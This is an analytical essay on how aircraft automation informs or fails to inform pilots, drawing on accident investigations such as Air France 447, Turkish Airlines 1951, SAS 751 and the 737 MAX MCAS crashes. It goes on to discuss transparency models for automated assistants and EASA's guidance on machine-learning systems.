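Other A330s and A340s had lost their speed readings in cruise, and BEA had enough data to study 13 of these events. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits and, apart from some deliberate descents, kept to within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. These outcomes could suggest that the displays were good enough and this crew flew badly, but they don't prove it.

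Those crews did better mainly because they left the aircraft more or less as it was. BEA found no sign that any of them had carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Four crews did not recognize that their airspeed was unreliable. In two cases, the crew switched the autopilot back on when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. The probes cleared within three minutes and 20 seconds in every case. The crews' survival is poor evidence that the displays made the failure clear, because these cases strongly suggest that a crew could survive it without understanding it.

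On a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM that came closer to disaster, the autopilot disconnected and both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees, but they responded to each stall warning by pushing it firmly down, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The Air France crew were therefore not the only pilots to pull back when startled, but it was much more unusual to keep pulling through a continuous stall warning. Even so, crews in similar events told investigators that the stall warning had surprised them, and many had thought it inconsistent with the situation.

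Thirteen safe outcomes are also too few to show that the failure was harmless. If one such event in 14 ended in a crash, a run of 13 safe flights would still happen 38 percent of the time, since (13/14)¹³ is about 0.38. The real risk was probably lower, because BEA knew of other events that it lacked the data to study.

The pilot's handling caused the stall, and most pilots would probably have handled the aircraft better. But the safety case for the A330 assumed that crews would quickly recognize lost airspeed and apply the procedure, and the 13 events contradicted that assumption. The airline, Airbus and the authorities had relied on the procedure for protection without noticing that crews were not using it.

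### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, three months before the Air France accident, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometers short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including all three pilots.

According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the aircraft's left radio altimeter was faulty and gave a height of −8 feet during the approach, while the right one was correct. A radio altimeter measures height by timing radio signals reflected from the ground. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, uses the left altimeter's reading and switches to the right one only if the system flags the left reading as unusable. The system accepted −8 feet as valid, so the autothrottle did not switch.

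Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally enters a mode that cuts the engines to idle. It does so when the radio height is below 27 feet, the wing flaps are extended far enough, a speed mode is active and the aircraft is not holding or moving to a selected altitude. The autothrottle was receiving a height of −8 feet, so the first condition was already met. The others were met when the aircraft began to follow the descent path to the runway, and the autothrottle cut the power. The autopilot was using the correct altimeter and kept flying the approach, raising the nose further and further to stay on the path as the speed fell.

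The mode annunciator displayed "RETARD", the name of the landing mode. This was accurate but strange to see so far above the ground, and nothing on the display connected it with the altimeter. The captain's screen showed −8 feet elsewhere, and he had remarked "radio altimeter" when the faulty height set off landing gear warnings. But the crew's manuals contained no procedure for this fault, and their training had not covered the system in enough detail for them to see the fault's significance. If the annunciator had shown "RETARD" next to "−8 FT", the height that triggered the mode, the crew would have had a much better chance of connecting the two.

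For a while, the engines' idle power was also what the pilots would have expected, because air traffic control had directed the aircraft onto the descent path from above and it had to slow down and lose height quickly. The fault began to look different from a normal approach only when the speed fell below the selected 144 knots, at 750 feet. The stall warning, which shakes the control column, started at 460 feet. An aircraft on a standard descent path at 140 knots takes about 24 seconds to lose those 290 feet, and the Dutch Safety Board also estimates that nobody was watching the speed and nose angle closely for about 24 seconds.

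The pilots were still working through the landing checklist, which the airline's rules required them to finish by 1,000 feet. The captain was also teaching the first officer, who was new to the route. A third pilot was there to watch for anything the other two missed. He pointed out the altimeter fault but didn't mention the falling speed until the stall warning had begun.

The first officer reacted at once to the warning by pushing the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over the controls, which probably interrupted the first officer, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. In this mode, it does so whenever a pilot lets go of the levers, unless someone has disconnected it. Nine seconds after the warning began, the levers were fully forward, but the aircraft had already stalled at a height of about 350 feet, too low to recover.

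Even without an explanation, the crew could have seen the speed falling on both main displays, where the box around it changed color and flashed at 126 knots. In 2004, after reviewing two incidents in which false heights had caused the mode to engage at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, Boeing had similarly concluded that pilots had enough warning to step in. The Dutch Safety Board listed the crew's failure to monitor the speed among the causes, but it also thought that Boeing should have told airlines about the problem.

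The Board's argument is stronger, because Boeing was relying on pilots to keep checking what they had delegated to the autothrottle. Boeing also explained that it could not write an in-flight checklist for the fault, because a checklist has to start from a failure that the crew can readily identify, and this one produced no alert. That is a fair point, but it means that pilots had neither an alert nor a checklist. Crews who coped with the fault did little to make it known. Shortly before the accident, two other Turkish Airlines crews had similar incidents and did not report them, because the fault could not be reproduced on the ground.

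### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, one of the four engines of a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. According to Lacagnina's *Uncontained Failure* (2013), oil leaking from a badly machined pipe started a fire inside the engine, which made a turbine disc burst. Pieces of the disc went through the wing, tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring. The crew heard two loud bangs, almost together, according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* (2010).

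The severed wiring affected many systems at once, and the computers reported the failures one after another. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the crew dealt with a "multitude of system failures" before landing safely back in Singapore. Nobody aboard was hurt, but falling debris slightly injured two people on the ground.

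The pilots kept the aircraft in a holding pattern near the airport and took about 50 minutes to work through the messages and the procedures for them. The ECAM lists the most urgent messages first, and the crew went through them in turn instead of trying to understand everything at once. In their preliminary report, the investigators emphasized this thorough and systematic approach, according to Australian Aviation's summary.

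The Qantas crew was unusually large. Sullivan (2010), in *Qantas Airbus A380 uncontained engine failure*, counts five flight crew among the 469 people aboard, so some could fly while others read and checked. Crew size alone can't explain the result, since all three pilots on the Turkish flight missed the falling speed. The Qantas crew also had enough height and speed to give them time to think, three remaining engines, and an aircraft they could still control.

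The crew also had an obvious starting point, because two bangs and a failed engine explained the messages that followed, even if they couldn't tell exactly which wires had been cut. The Air France copilots had a shorter list of messages but no such starting point. To them, the lost speeds, the disconnected autopilot and the change of control law probably looked like several failures instead of one.

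### Contradictory, unexplained and excessive signals

| | Air France 447 | Turkish Airlines 1951 | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computers had detected | The measured speeds disagreed | No fault: they accepted −8 feet as valid | Failures in many systems |
| What the crew saw or heard | A list of consequences, changing steering guidance, a stall warning that came and went | "RETARD", −8 feet on one display, falling speed | Two bangs, then a long series of messages |
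| What the crew could infer | The speed readings were unreliable and the climb was costing speed | The altimeter was faulty and the power was at idle, but not that one had caused the other | An engine had failed and damaged other systems |
| Time | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning | About 24 seconds from the first drop below the selected speed to the stall warning | About 50 minutes spent on the messages |

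Contradictory signals are probably the hardest of these problems for a crew to resolve, because each signal gives a reason to distrust the others. BEA also describes two accidents in 1996 in which Boeing 757s crashed into the sea after their crews got overspeed and stall warnings at the same time. The Birgenair aircraft had a blocked pitot probe, and the Aeroperu aircraft had tape over its pressure sensors.

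The Aeroperu pilots had about 30 minutes, so lack of time was not their main problem. They asked air traffic control for their altitude and relied on the answer. But the controller's figure was transmitted by the aircraft and came from the same faulty equipment as their altimeter reading, so it was not the independent check they thought it was. Extra time helps a crew only if they can consult a source that the fault doesn't affect.

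An unexplained signal is easier to deal with in principle, since a pilot can respond to it without knowing the cause. A pilot who saw "RETARD" far above the runway could have disconnected the autothrottle and added power by hand. But an unexplained signal is also easy to dismiss, especially when the aircraft seems to be behaving normally.

Too many signals do more harm when there is little time to read them, as on flight 447. Its ECAM had room for seven lines, and the messages changed quickly. From 2:10:18 to 2:10:25, during the steepest part of the climb, the copilot who was not flying read them aloud in no clear order. None of the messages identified the problem. A single line reporting unreliable airspeed would have been quicker to read and would have pointed to the right procedure.

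### What changed afterwards

Regulators and airlines acted fastest on the equipment. Air France had begun fitting a newer type of pitot probe two days before the accident, and by 11 June 2009 it had fitted them to all its A330s and A340s. The European regulator, EASA, then restricted the older probes. In 2010 it told crews not to re-engage the autopilot after such a failure until the airspeed readings had been consistent for 30 seconds. New probes make the failure rarer, but they don't help a crew that has lost its airspeed readings for another reason.

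BEA's recommendations on displays went to the heart of the problem. It asked EASA to:

- study a dedicated warning for cases where the computers detect a fault like this one;
- review whether flight directors should return without any action by the crew, and stop them from contradicting a stall warning;
- decide when aircraft need a visual stall warning as well as a spoken one;
- review the rule that silences the stall warning at very low measured speeds.

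The BEA had already asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an instrument that shows pilots the angle of attack directly. None of the changes the BEA listed in July 2012 altered the displays, though most of these recommendations were new at the time.

EASA had meanwhile asked its test pilots to use an Airbus simulator to reassess how serious the loss of several probes would be, and they confirmed the existing rating of "major". BEA doubted the assumptions about crew behavior behind that rating. A test pilot who knows which failure is coming can show that the aircraft remains flyable, but can't show how a surprised crew will interpret the messages at night.

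After the Schiphol crash, the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing to make the radio altimeters more reliable, and asked regulators to ensure that the autothrottle no longer responded this way to a false height. It also asked Boeing and the regulators to assess a spoken low-speed warning and to require one if it worked. Boeing had sent the facts of the accident to all 737 operators within about a week. In the Australian investigation, ATSB (2013) asked the US and European regulators to revise their guidance on limiting the damage from exploding engines, which would reduce the number of failures a crew faces at once.

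Training changed more visibly than displays. In the summer of 2009, Air France gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session that included high-altitude flight in alternate law and the approach to a stall. In 2013 the FAA gave US airlines until 2019 to begin simulator training in recovery from full stalls, mainly in response to another stall accident, the Colgan Air crash of February 2009. EASA extended its certification standards to cover ice crystals in 2015. Angle-of-attack indicators were still not compulsory on airliners when the Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019 renewed debate about what pilots should be able to see.

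## What happens when pilots are not told that a system exists or has failed?

The Air France and Turkish Airlines crews could not identify the cause of what they saw, but they knew that their aircraft had a flight director and an autothrottle. Other crews have had to deal with automatic functions they had never heard of. A mode label is little help to pilots who have never learned that the mode exists, and they cannot deliberately switch off a system they don't know about.

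### SAS flight 751

On 27 December 1991, an MD-81 of the Scandinavian airline SAS took off from Stockholm with 129 people aboard and clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off and damaged the fan blades of both rear-mounted engines. According to the Swedish accident board's report, *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (SHK, 1993), the right engine began to surge about 25 seconds into the flight. In a surge, the airflow through the engine repeatedly breaks down with loud bangs. Pilots normally stop a surge by reducing thrust.

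The captain pulled the right thrust lever back a little, but the surging continued. Neither pilot knew that the aircraft had a function, later named Automatic Thrust Restoration, that pushes the levers forward when one engine loses thrust. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81* traces the function to airlines' practice of cutting thrust soon after take-off to reduce noise. If an engine failed at that point, the aircraft could start to descend unless the other engine quickly regained power. The MD-81's autothrottle could only move both levers together, and the designers assumed that advancing the lever of a failed engine would do no harm. But a surging engine is still running, so advancing its lever adds fuel and makes the surge worse.

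The function activates when, among other things, the engines' pressure ratios differ by at least 0.25 and their fan speeds by at least 7 percent. The first surge produced differences of 0.286 and 19.4 percent. About ten seconds later, the levers began to creep forward. By the time the captain acted, the right lever had advanced by about 7 percent of its full travel, which canceled most of his correction:

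**10 percent back − 7 percent forward = 3 percent below the take-off setting**

When he let go, the lever started forward again. The left lever moved from about 65 percent of its travel at take-off to 89 percent, and then the left engine began to surge too. Both engines broke up within two seconds of each other, 78 seconds after the aircraft's nose lifted. The captain glided down to a field, and everyone aboard survived.

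SHK could not establish whether the captain's full correction would have stopped the first surge, but it concluded that the left engine would probably not have surged if it had stayed at its original thrust.

The mode annunciator switched from "CLMP" to "EPR G/A", a different button lit up on the thrust panel, and the levers moved. But the function had no dedicated light, and the pilots were struggling to read even the engine instruments because of the vibration.

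The manufacturer had described the function in two manuals, in one case under a heading about noise-reduction procedures that SAS didn't use. SHK thought that SAS should have found the description by reading carefully. Thomas Haueter of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued in a letter that SHK printed with its report that SAS had the necessary information, that the crew had recognized the surge, and that their failure to reduce thrust enough had contributed to the accident.

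Haueter also criticized the crew for not using the emergency checklist. SHK answered this well with a simulator trial, in which just reaching the first action on the checklist took about as long as the engines had lasted. His point about thrust is harder to dismiss, since the captain could have pulled the lever back much further. But the captain was cautiously correcting what he believed was a fault in one engine, and he didn't know that the automation was undoing his correction and putting the other engine at risk. In 1992 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that made disconnecting the autothrottle the first step in dealing with a surge during take-off.

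### How MCAS worked

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots also adjust the stabilizer themselves, which they call trimming, so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

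The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original design of MCAS, which operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS started again.

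The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, and a high reading from either one could activate MCAS. If a sensor stuck at a high reading, the angle never appeared to return to normal, so the cycle could repeat for as long as the pilot kept trimming.

According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, neither the pilots' manuals nor their training covered MCAS. But Boeing had discussed the system with Indonesian regulators in April 2017, when they came to examine the new aircraft.

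Manuals can reasonably leave out some background functions. Certification rules exclude information "not directly related to airworthiness or not under the control of the crew", and pilots would gain little from a detailed account of every small automatic correction. But MCAS was a poor candidate for omission, because Boeing was relying on pilots to stop it if it went wrong.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

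On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The false reading set off the stall warning on the captain's side. It also distorted his airspeed and altitude readings, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct both. Alerts then showed that the two pilots' readings disagreed.

These alerts directed the crew to the wrong problem. The captain asked for the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer didn't perform them and took about four minutes to find the checklist. The checklist required the crew to compare the airspeed displays once the aircraft was stable and in trim, and to treat the airspeed as unreliable if the displays differed by more than 20 knots. MCAS kept putting the aircraft out of trim, and the displays differed by only about 15 knots, so even a crew that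 knew the checklist well would have had trouble completing it.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it each time with his trim switches, then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. Soon afterwards, an eight-second activation moved the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. Further activations put the aircraft more out of trim. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, while certification rules allow 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

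KNKT also criticized the crew's communication and noted that the first officer's training records showed earlier difficulties with aircraft handling. Better teamwork might have saved the flight, but the captain could not warn the first officer about MCAS and may not have realized that the repeated nose-down movements were the main danger.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar fault shortly after leaving Addis Ababa and crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. The reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The stall warning began, the captain's airspeed and altitude readings became unreliable, and MCAS trimmed the nose down after the crew retracted the flaps.

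Pilots had some information about the hazard by the time of the Ethiopian flight. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered that the flight manual describe the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. Under the revised instructions, pilots were to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches and leave the switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, so they had correctly identified at least part of the problem.

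The crew knew how to disconnect MCAS, and did so by disconnecting the motor that moves the stabilizer. This did not reverse the nose-down trim MCAS had already applied, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column to stay level. With the motor disconnected, they could adjust the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand, and they found that this didn't work. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

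### The missing alert

An "AOA DISAGREE" alert could have shown both crews that their angle-of-attack sensors gave different values. The certified design included this alert on every 737 MAX, but the software supplier had made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which most airlines, including Lion Air, had not bought. Pilots who knew the alert from older 737s could reasonably take its absence to mean that the sensors agreed.

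According to KNKT, neither Boeing nor the FAA caught the error before the aircraft entered service. Boeing found it soon afterwards, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled a fix for the next update of the display software. One of its reasons was that maintenance staff could still get other alerts about the sensors.

The maintenance done the night before the accident shows why that reasoning is weak. After the previous flight, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts, and an engineer followed the altitude procedure, which involved cleaning air-pressure lines. Neither the altitude nor the airspeed procedure included checking the angle-of-attack values. The procedure for an "AOA DISAGREE" message did, and KNKT concluded that it would have revealed the faulty sensor.

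The alert's value to the pilots is less certain. It would have pointed them to the right sensor and given them a reason to doubt the stall warning. But pilots who had never heard of MCAS would not have had a reason to connect the sensor with the stabilizer, and they had no procedure for a false angle-of-attack reading. The crew needed to know both that the sensor had failed and what the failure could make the aircraft do.

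### What the certification tests left out

Boeing had considered during certification that MCAS might activate by mistake. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would readily recognize the movement, counter it with normal use of the controls, immediately trim away the extra force, and follow any memorized procedure. It therefore rated the hazard "major", a less serious rating than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", meaning that it could increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control.

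The rating determines how much protection a design needs. The more confidently a manufacturer can rely on pilots to correct a failure, the less it has to do to prevent it. Pilots in effect became the backup for a single sensor, though nobody had told them.

Boeing studied one version of the failure in which MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could, and another in which the stabilizer ran for three seconds. It also considered a movement that continued until the pilot reacted, and rated it no more severe than the three-second case.

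In 2016, Boeing increased the maximum movement from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low speed. Engineers decided by analysis that the three-second case needed no new simulator test, since the full movement was the more demanding one. The Lion Air data show how different the two had become. A trim unit is about one degree, so the eight-second activation near the end of the flight moved the stabilizer at:

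**2 degrees ÷ 8 seconds = 0.25 degrees per second**

At this rate, the stabilizer moves 0.75 degrees in three seconds, less than a third of the new 2.5-degree maximum. Boeing evaluated the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator and rated it only "minor" at low speed. In its tests, the stabilizer reached or passed the limit before the pilots recovered, and they could recover with the control column alone. A slow reaction to a single activation was therefore not enough to make the aircraft uncontrollable.

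The simulated failure differed from the real one mainly in what the pilots saw and heard, because Boeing's testers moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate the false sensor reading that would have caused MCAS to move it.

| | Simulator tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the movement | Direct command to the stabilizer | MCAS responding to a false angle of attack |
| Moving trim wheel, heavier column, nose dropping | Yes | Yes |
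| Stall warning | No | Yes, from about lift-off |
| Airspeed and altitude alerts | No | Yes |

In the simulator tests, the moving stabilizer was the only problem. On the accident flights, it began moving when the pilots were already dealing with several other warnings, including a stall warning. The tests showed that pilots could overcome the movement, but they could not show how quickly pilots would identify it among the other signals.

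In September 2019, the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. The NTSB found that on all three Lion Air and Ethiopian flights with the fault, the crews responded differently from what Boeing had assumed. The FAA allowed such assumptions in its guidance without clearly telling manufacturers to consider simultaneous alerts, so the NTSB was concerned that other aircraft might have the same weakness.

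In seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers reassess existing aircraft, to notify foreign regulators, and to develop validated methods for testing how pilots respond. It also called for displays that help a crew find the most urgent action when many alerts appear at once. The NTSB compared the MAX crews' difficulties with those on Air France 447. The BEA's request for a dedicated warning had ended in February 2019 with a response rated only "partially adequate".

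These problems were already known. An FAA team wrote in 1996 that secondary alerts could hide the main failure, and a joint study by the FAA and industry in 2002 found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make a mistake with a particular design.

### Did an existing procedure cover the fault?

Boeing argued that pilots didn't need a special procedure for MCAS because they already had one for a runaway stabilizer, which would work whatever the cause. If the stabilizer kept moving by itself, the crew would notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the column getting heavier. They would then hold the column, switch off the automatic systems, use the cutout switches and trim by hand.

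The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same fault. Their stall warning began just after take-off and lasted about 96 minutes. The captain compared the instruments, decided that his were wrong, and gave control to the first officer, who found the column too heavy to hold. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain recognized a runaway stabilizer and used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer motor. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched the motor off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

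This flight is the best evidence for Boeing's argument because the crew used the existing procedure to stop MCAS without knowing the system existed. The captain confirmed that the procedure worked by turning the fault on and off.

The crew had help that a manufacturer could not assume every crew would have. A third pilot traveling in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving. An engineer had told the captain that the left angle-of-attack sensor had just been replaced, which may have made him quicker to doubt his instruments. Even so, the crew did not use the cutout switches until 2 minutes and 22 seconds after the captain had reported an instrument failure to air traffic control.

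MCAS also behaved differently from the continuous runaway that Boeing expected pilots to recognize. It moved the stabilizer for up to about ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilot trimmed. On any 737, the speed trim system can also move the stabilizer automatically in normal flight, so a turning trim wheel isn't alarming in itself. The captain on the Denpasar flight thought he was seeing this system and reported afterwards that it had been "running to the wrong direction", probably because of the difference in airspeed.

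That mistaken explanation did little harm during the flight but mattered a great deal when the captain filled in the maintenance log. He reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but not the stall warning, which he thought was a consequence of the other faults. He also left out the runaway stabilizer and the use of the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position after landing. The engineer therefore looked for an airspeed or altitude fault, and the next crew took off without knowing that the stabilizer had run away.

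The captain was required to report all the defects, and KNKT criticized him for not doing so. But he would have been much more likely to mention the stabilizer if he had known that a faulty sensor could move it. He had also continued to Jakarta partly because none of his three checklists told him to land at the nearest suitable airport. Because he did not understand the failure, he could not properly judge how dangerous it was or explain it to the engineer.

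The Ethiopian flight shows another gap in Boeing's argument. That crew had the procedure and apparently used the switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim when they did. However well the pilots flew, the procedure's results depended heavily on when they used it and whether they had trimmed the nose up first.

### What changed on the 737 MAX

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Boeing also updated the manuals and training. The FAA cleared the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, with a working sensor-disagreement alert and mandatory simulator training.

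The MCAS redesign improves safety more than the new information alone would have. A pilot who knows about the original MCAS still has to recognize it among several alarms, while the new version should not repeatedly counter the pilot's inputs. The information still matters because the remaining alerts can be just as confusing when a sensor fails.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of systems that can affect control of the aircraft without a pilot's command, including how those systems can fail. It also directs the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant design changes consider realistic pilot response times. This addresses the assumption behind the MCAS rating, but its effect will depend on how manufacturers determine realistic response times. A test that presents pilots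 with only one symptom could still produce a misleadingly short time.

The law also required airliners certified after December 2022 to have an alerting system that helps crews decide which problem to deal with first. The 737 doesn't have one, and two versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, were still awaiting certification as the deadline approached. Congress exempted them in December 2022 but required the whole MAX fleet to have an additional angle-of-attack value, calculated from other flight data, and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

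The computers can compare the additional value with the readings from two sensors that disagree. The ability to silence a false warning would have spared the Denpasar crew an hour and a half of noise. But US law lets airlines fly older MAX aircraft without these changes until three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10. The FAA had not certified it by the end of 2025, so the deadline cannot fall before the end of 2028.

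### Smoke from a safety device

The MAX's engines contain another automatic function that pilots may not fully understand. If something badly damages the fan of a CFM LEAP-1B engine, a load reduction device separates the fan rotor from the rest of the engine so that the fan's vibrations don't damage the surrounding structure. According to Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System*, this happened on two flights in 2023, near Havana and New Orleans. Smoke then entered both aircraft. The New Orleans flight, a Southwest Airlines 737, hit a bird shortly after take-off, and the cockpit filled with "acrid white smoke" (Mexico Business News, *NTSB Calls for LEAP-1B Fixes; Boeing Plans Update by 1Q26*, 2025).

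Unlike MCAS on the accident flights, the device worked as its designers intended, but it had a dangerous side effect that pilots could reduce. EASA's *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025) records that the smoke cleared after a first officer pulled the engine fire switch. Pilots can do this without knowing exactly how the rotor separates, but they need to know that smoke may follow a bird strike and which action will stop it.

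In June 2025, the NTSB's *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* made five recommendations. The only urgent one was for the FAA to ensure that airlines told their crews about the New Orleans incident and Boeing's changes to the manuals. Boeing had made those changes in 2024, and Southwest had notified its pilots after the two events, according to Air Freight News. The FAA told FlightGlobal that it agreed with the recommendations and had already alerted operators. The NTSB was still concerned that some pilots might not understand the device. The SAS case had shown that a crew may not know about a system even when a manual describes it.

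The NTSB's other recommendations dealt mainly with the equipment. It asked Boeing and CFM to finish a software change that would close an air valve sooner, which would limit the smoke and reduce the crew's workload. It asked regulators to require that change and to check related engines on the Airbus A320neo and the Chinese C919. As of July 2025, EASA knew of no similar smoke events on the A320neo.

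Boeing initially planned to have the software ready by the first quarter of 2026. Broderick reported in *Boeing and CFM Are Closing In On Leap Safety Fix* that CFM was close to finishing its work and that the FAA planned to mandate the change. Until an aircraft has the new software, its pilots remain an important part of the protection against smoke. They may have to act during take-off or landing, when they have the least time to look anything up.

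## What should a system tell its supervisor, and when?

The 737 MAX crews needed more information about MCAS than they had, but a cockpit that displayed every fact about every system would be unreadable. Designers have to choose what to show, and researchers and regulators have proposed several methods for choosing. These methods are easiest to compare by applying them all to one hypothetical example.

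### A recommendation to divert

An airliner is circling near its destination while a thunderstorm passes over the airport. A software assistant on board compares other airports and recommends one. Eastport has a long runway and light winds. Northfield is slightly nearer, but its crosswind is 27 knots and the airline's limit is 30. The assistant recommends Eastport.

The aircraft has 3,600 kg of fuel and burns 40 kg a minute. It needs 2,800 kg to reach Eastport and land with the legally required reserve untouched, so the pilots can put off the decision for:

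**(3,600 − 2,800) ÷ 40 = 20 minutes**

In a second version, the storm has cleared and the crew is about to start the approach when another aircraft gets stuck on the only runway. By now 2,820 kg of fuel is left:

**(2,820 − 2,800) ÷ 40 = 0.5 minutes, or 30 seconds**

Northfield needs only 2,600 kg, so it stays available for another five minutes. Pilots who miss the deadline for Eastport can still land, but they will have to accept a difficult crosswind or use some of their reserve.

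### Goals, reasons and outcomes

The best-known model is in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), in which Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to robots and software agents. As Chen, Barnes and colleagues later summarized it, the first level covers the agent's current actions and plans, the second its reasoning, and the third its projection of what will happen. The first level also includes the agent's goals, and the third includes the projection's uncertainty.

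| What the assistant shows | Twenty minutes left | Thirty seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: goal and action | Recommends Eastport, to land with the full reserve; route drawn on the map | "DIVERT EASTPORT", with the route ready to accept |
| Level 2: reasoning | Winds, runway lengths and fuel for both airports, and the age of each weather report | "NORTHFIELD CROSSWIND 27" |
| Level 3: outcome and uncertainty | Leaving now means landing with 800 kg above the reserve; last chance to leave at 14:20; storm likely to clear between 14:10 and 14:40 | A countdown from 30 seconds |

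The levels are not in order of importance. With twenty minutes left, the third level is probably the most useful, because the pilots learn from it that they don't have to decide yet and could reasonably wait to see whether the storm clears by 14:15. With thirty seconds left, they need the action and the deadline, and the system has to leave out most of the reasoning.

The assistant should still give some of its reasoning. A pilot who sees only "DIVERT EASTPORT" can obey or refuse but has nothing to check. The crosswind figure takes a second or two to read, and it could expose an error. If the figure is well above the 10-knot wind a controller has just reported at Northfield, the assistant is probably using an old weather report.

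Chen's levels describe what a system displays, which may differ from what a person understands. The nine 747 pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing had Level 1 information and had to work out the consequence themselves. A Level 3 message, such as "WILL NOT DESCEND AT NEXT POINT", would have given them the consequence.

### The machine's picture of the crew

Joseph Lyons, a US Air Force researcher, proposed a wider model in 2013. Under part of this model, a robot should convey its purpose, its current task and abilities, the principles behind its decisions, and what it has detected in its surroundings. This overlaps heavily with Chen's model, although Lyons gives the surroundings their own category. For the diversion assistant, that category would include which weather reports it has received and whether it has registered the blocked runway.

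The rest of Lyons's model covers the machine's information about the people. The machine should show its model of the division of work and, where it monitors people, its estimates of their stress or fatigue. Suppose the pilots accept Eastport. Each pilot may assume that the assistant has also sent the new route to air traffic control, when it has only loaded the route into the flight computer. A line reading "ATC NOT INFORMED" would prevent that mistake, and Chen's three levels don't specifically call for it.

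Monitoring the pilots themselves is harder to justify. An assistant that detected overload could shorten its messages, but it could also mistake concentration for overload and leave out something important. Pilots also have reason to worry about who else will see the data. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants their operational data protected from commercial exploitation and punitive use, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on the European rules.

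### Observable, predictable, directable

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who study how people and robots work together, use three other terms. A system is observable if its partners can see its relevant state, predictable if they can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them, and directable if they can change what it does. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a 2018 review, describes observability and predictability together as one of the most common ways of understanding transparency in work with robots.

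Directability concerns control more than information, but the information can be useless without it. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently identified the stabilizer as a problem but still could not move it by hand. In the diversion, the pilots may know that a passenger needs a hospital and that Eastport's is an hour's drive from the airport. The assistant remains useful if they can enter these facts and get a new recommendation, but if they can only accept or reject Eastport, they have to compare the airports again on their own.

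Predictability also differs from Chen's third level, because a system can be predictable without displaying any forecast. An assistant that always recommended the nearest airport within the crosswind limit would need almost no explanation, because pilots could work out its answer in advance and would notice at once if it was wrong. An assistant that weighs forty factors may choose better on average, but pilots will depend much more on what it displays. Bainbridge's argument that computers should use methods operators can follow applies here, and designers should consider the simpler assistant before writing explanations for the complicated one.

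### What EASA asks for

EASA has turned similar ideas into design objectives. Its Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, offers guidance for aviation systems that use machine learning. EASA separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from operational explainability, which means giving users understandable information on how the system reached its results. Users include pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers.

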